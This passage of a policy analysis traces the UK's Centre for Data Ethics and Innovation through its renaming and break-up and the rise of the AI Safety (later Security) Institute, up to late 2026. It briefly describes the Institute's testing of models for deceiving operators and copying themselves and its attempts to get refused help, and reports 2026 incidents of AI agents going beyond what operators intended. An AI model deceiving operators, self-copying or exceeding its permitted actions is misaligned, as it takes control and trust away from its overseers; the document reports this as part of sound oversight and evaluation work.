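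The CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) contains warm accounts by four members, including Lawrence, of their time there. Marion Oswald, one of them, said that governments needed "expert, constructive, critical friends" and that the Centre filled this role, perhaps uniquely within a government structure. She hoped it would keep its distinct identity "despite the disbanding of the Advisory Board", but it was renamed less than five months later.

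### From Centre to Unit to separate teams

On 6 February 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "data ethics" from the title. The Unit said the new name more accurately reflected its mission, which was to develop tools that help organisations adopt AI responsibly and so support economic growth (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024).

The government maintains that the renaming did not alter the remit. Ian Murray repeated this in October 2025, though he added that the body's functions had evolved since 2018 (Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). The claim is accurate about February 2024 but would be misleading about the whole period, because the important change had come in 2021. The standards committee had endorsed the government's plan for the Centre to look for gaps in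 regulation and advise regulators on AI. DSIT told the committee in *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology input to the Committee on Standards* (2024) that other teams at the centre of government now had this role, and that the Unit would continue to give regulators "some support".

The Unit lasted less than a year. In January 2025 DSIT divided its work among three parts of the department, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) explained:

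- **The Government Digital Service** took the work on responsible use of AI and data in the public sector, including algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies, which allow organisations to analyse data while revealing less of it.
- **The AI Opportunities Unit** took AI assurance and the Manchester Prize, an annual £1 million award for AI.
- **The Digital Inclusion team** took the research on public attitudes.

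The Unit justified its own break-up by arguing that specialists have more influence when they work beside the people who build and buy the technology. There is some support for this. Lawrence had praised the Centre's staff for turning conflicting advice into practical policy, and Oswald had praised their willingness to get into the "nitty-gritty". The transparency standard needed pressure from ministers, and the team responsible for it is now in the same organisation as the government's other data ethics specialists. An independent body could have kept recommending the standard without being able to make departments use it.

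But a specialist inside a delivery team has less freedom to say in public that a project should not go ahead. According to the notice, the Government Digital Service would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The panel might restore some outside scrutiny, but it would be advising the service that created it. The notice was the last post on the Unit's blog.

It is hard to tell whether the work gained or lost staff in the process. The Centre had the equivalent of 29.9 full-time staff in March 2023, according to a written answer by Murray, and the Unit had about 32.9 a year later, so the body did not shrink in the year it lost its board and its name. There are no comparable figures for the period after the break-up, and ministers' answers conflict.

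On 20 October 2025, Murray told Parliament that the Unit's public sector work had joined the Government Digital Service, as the January notice had said (Murray, 2025, *Innovation*). The next day, asked about staff numbers, he said there was "no direct equivalence" between the Unit's functions and the service's. He said that DSIT had "disbanded" the Unit "as a distinct directorate" and moved its functions into "other DSIT policy teams".

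The first answer is much more likely to be right about where the work went, because it matches the Unit's own account and the service now runs the transparency standard. The second may mean only that no single team in the service corresponds to the old Unit. The question was how many people were doing equivalent work in the service and elsewhere in DSIT, but Murray gave no number for either.

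## Why did the government turn to the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute?

In 2023, DSIT let the Centre's board lapse while recruiting AI researchers for a new team. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had convinced ministers that they did not understand the most capable AI models well enough and needed people who could test them directly.

### From ChatGPT to the Taskforce

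Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State at DSIT, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The government's existing AI policy, set out in a white paper in March 2023, left regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, but none of them had the staff to examine a general-purpose model before its developer released it.

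In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. According to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the Taskforce's jobs were to research AI safety, find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen the UK's own capabilities. By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

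In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as "a start-up inside government" with a mission from the Prime Minister. It argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for dangerous capabilities, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

The Taskforce hired quickly. Computer Weekly reported in September that the Taskforce's researchers had over 50 years of collective experience at the frontier of AI, and that some had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and specialist safety organisations. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had led Sunak's domestic private office. Hogarth wrote in his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, that by the end of October the research team had tripled in capacity and the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations.

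The government had turned down the Centre's request for a power to order online platforms to give researchers access to their data. For frontier AI, ministers negotiated for access to models instead. In June 2023 Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research. Negotiating was much faster than legislating, but the companies could change their minds.

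### The Institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the summit's second day, Donelan (2023) told a Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the Taskforce was moving into "a more permanent structure". The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* used the phrase "permanent footing", but neither phrase meant that the body would have a basis in statute.

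The Institute inherited only the Taskforce's safety research and testing. The work on public sector uses and British capabilities stayed in other parts of DSIT, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.

DSIT gave the Institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". It argued that a government body should do this mainly because most testing took place inside the leading companies, where nobody else could verify the results, and because only governments had the secret knowledge needed to test for some threats to national security. DSIT also had an economic motive, as it wanted to make the UK a global hub for safety research and expected safer AI to lead to wider adoption.

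The department hoped to move the discussion from "the speculative and philosophical" towards the scientific. The Centre, whose first board had included a philosopher and a bishop, was less suited to this than a team of machine-learning researchers.

### How the Institute tests models

Developers often let the Institute test a model before they release it. To measure dangerous capabilities, researchers may ask the model questions that a weapons scientist would need to answer, or give it software tools and tell it to break into a simulated computer network. They compare its results with those of earlier models or human experts. To test safeguards, they try to make the model give help that its developer has trained it to refuse. They also look for behaviour that could make a model hard to control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

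DSIT said from the start that such tests might miss some of a model's abilities and could not guarantee that safeguards worked. The Institute therefore does not certify models as safe, and it has no say over whether a company releases one.

In one 2026 study, the AI Security Institute, as the AI Safety Institute is now called, compared leading open-weight models with closed ones on cyber tasks. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and once it is released, its developer cannot take it back or monitor how people use it. Recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that learns of a new hacking ability in a closed model therefore has less time to prepare before the same ability is freely available.

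The AI Security Institute has also published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brought together two years of its test results, and Inspect, free testing software that several other countries' institutes use (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

### The two bodies compared

The Centre and the Institute have little in common apart from their legal position. The Centre advised on how organisations should use data and AI, while the Institute studies what particular models can do.

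| | The Centre | The Institute |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject matter** | Uses of data and AI across business and public services, including online targeting and algorithmic bias | The most advanced AI models, mainly their security risks |
| **Expertise** | Civil servants, with a board from science, philosophy, business and the church | Machine-learning researchers, with specialists in areas such as cyber attacks and biology |
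| **Budget** | £2.5 million for 2019–20 | £100 million for the Taskforce at its launch; part of a £500 million package in the 2026 Budget |
| **Staff** | Equivalent of 29.9 full-time staff in March 2023 | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 |
| **Access to companies' systems** | No special access and no power to demand information | Access to models, often before release, by voluntary agreement |
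| **Outside board** | Yes, until September 2023, with published minutes | Advisory board inherited from the Taskforce |
| **Duty to publish** | None in law; ministers promised an annual report to Parliament, then dropped it in 2021 | None in law; it shares findings where it considers this safe and appropriate |
| **Legal status** | Expert committee inside a department, with no statute | Part of DSIT, then of the Cabinet Office from July 2026, with no statute |

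The Institute has clearly had far more money than the Centre ever did, though their budgets are hard to compare exactly. The £100 million was an initial investment for all three of the Taskforce's jobs, while the Centre's £2.5 million was for one year. The latest money also covers more than the Institute. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget's £500 million pays for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The office did not give the Institute's share.

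The staff figures also cover different things, because the Institute's includes only technical researchers. It had 23 in February 2024, when its third progress report set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It passed 30 in May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, which also announced an office in San Francisco, close to the main American developers.

### Did the Institute displace the Centre?

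In September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT came out, ministers decided not to give the Centre a statute, so the later creation of the AI Safety Institute cannot have been the reason.

The events of September 2023 look more like displacement. On 7 September, two days before the Centre's board closed, the Taskforce announced an advisory board. DSIT defended the closure by saying it could draw on experts without a formal board, yet it had given the Taskforce one that same week. The department evidently still wanted outside advisers, but on a different subject. The Taskforce's board included Paul Christiano, who ran a research organisation working on AI alignment, and Dame Helen Stokes-Lampard, a former chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners.

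There is no sign that the government paid for the Taskforce by cutting the Centre. The Centre's staff grew slightly in the year it lost its board. When DSIT split up the Unit in January 2025, it sent none of the work to the Institute. In the Institute's founding paper, DSIT had listed the Centre among the organisations whose work the Institute would build on when testing for effects on society.

The Centre did lose ministers' attention. The Taskforce had a mission from the Prime Minister, a director from his private office and a summit to prepare for. The Centre had no obvious champion, and its board members had worried about the competition at their last meeting. The turn to frontier AI probably made the board easier to drop, but the Centre was already weak.

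### The argument over priorities

Before he joined the government, Hogarth warned in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 that a few companies were racing towards what he called "God-like AI" with very little democratic oversight. That September, the Frontier AI Taskforce warned more specifically that a model approaching human ability at writing software could make cyber attacks worse, and that one that became better at modelling biology could increase the threat from biological weapons. On this view, the government had to build expertise before the dangerous models arrived, because doing so afterwards would take too long.

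Neil Lawrence, the last chair of the Centre's board, objected to framing policy around artificial general intelligence, usually understood as a system that can match people at almost any mental task. He thinks the idea is confused, and has compared it to an "artificial general vehicle". No vehicle is best for every journey, since lorries, bicycles and aeroplanes each suit different ones. In his view, intelligence also depends on the task and the setting.

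A former member of the board contrasted the attention paid to frontier AI with the tools that organisations were already using to make decisions about people. Many of those tools are much simpler than ChatGPT. A test of frontier models would never cover a council's system for predicting which families need help, even if that system was unfair.

Events since then have supported Hogarth's case for testing. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every five months since late 2024, according to the Institute's tests. He also described several incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, including one that the Institute reported. In a letter of 29 November 2026, which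 Burnham quoted to MPs the next day, the Institute warned that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

Lawrence's objection does not count against most of this work, because the Institute can measure whether a model can break into a network without deciding whether the model has general intelligence. The former board member's point is harder to answer, because nothing the Institute has learned about frontier models reduces the risks from tools already in use. Addressing those risks required a second team with comparable support, but ministers were reducing the Centre's support while increasing the Institute's.

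The disagreement has continued inside government. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Bias and the new name

In February 2025, a month after the Unit's break-up, Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State at DSIT, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts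 as bias and ...".

The word "always" was wrong, at least on paper. In 2023 DSIT listed effects on society, specifically including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as one of four areas for the Institute's first tests, and suggested that the Institute might develop ways to check training data for bias. In February 2024 the Institute recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts. Kyle may still have been right that bias was never the team's main concern.

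Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Safety Institute's scope. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations.

Kyle answered the point about bias in the statement itself, saying that his department dealt with it elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of tackling bias and discrimination. Dividing the work makes sense, because researchers who specialise in weapons and hacking are not obviously the right people to judge a recruitment tool. But both of Kyle's examples came from the Centre, and DSIT had just abolished the unit that ran them. The department still worked on bias, but no single body had it as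 its main job any longer.

### Plans for a statute

Labour, which won the 2024 election, had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* noted. In opposition, Kyle had said a Labour government would use a statutory code to make companies share their test results. In November 2024, as Secretary of State, he said he would legislate to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and turn the Institute into an arm's-length body.

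The government has not put the Institute on a statutory footing or given it binding regulatory functions. When a member of the Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would give the Institute such functions, the minister described the Institute's role as scientific research into the most serious emerging risks (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the next session, had no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The government did plan a Regulating for Growth Bill. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, it would create a statutory footing for "sandboxes", schemes that temporarily relax existing rules so that companies can test new products.

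The Institute's lack of legal powers soon became a problem. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The Institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who concluded that it could no longer rely on such access.

*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and stop a company from deploying a dangerous system. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had complained in 2018 that the Centre had no statutory basis.

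The Centre's supporters wanted a statute mainly to protect its independence from ministers, whereas the committee's case for one has more to do with the Institute's dependence on companies. But the Institute is exposed to ministers too. After Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, he broke up DSIT and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The Institute has benefited under Burnham so far, and he has credited Sunak with founding a "global asset", but a prime minister who thought less of it could close it as easily as Burnham moved it.

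By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced an AI bill. On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement on AI safety, which he wants to reach during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The only legislation in the Prime Minister's Office announcement was a cyber security bill.

### Who advises ministers now

No single body has taken over the Centre's original job of advising ministers on the ethics of data and AI. On 30 November, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair. Cabinet committees consist of ministers, so this one can settle disputes between departments but does not provide outside advice. He also has a new AI Taskforce in his office, a different team from Hogarth's, to lead the government's AI strategy.

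The Prime Minister is also supposed to have a personal adviser on AI. Jade Leung held that post and was the Institute's chief technology officer until the end of September, when she gave up both full-time roles, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stays on as the Institute's vice-chair and the new taskforce's security adviser. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course".

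All of this puts security expertise close to the Prime Minister, while the people who inherited the Centre's work are further away. The Government Digital Service, which runs the algorithmic transparency standard, has moved to a new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and responsibility for public sector AI adoption has gone to the Cabinet Office. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described technology policy as scattered across government. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that parts of the former DSIT still had no new department.

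Burnham's four principles for an international agreement are that people should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should be a force for good. None of them mentions discrimination or unfair decisions about individuals. Parliament has paid more attention to these problems. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists equality and non-discrimination first among the key risks. According to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026), the committee called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" to cover the whole AI supply chain. Such a body would be a regulator, with powers that the government never planned to give the Centre.
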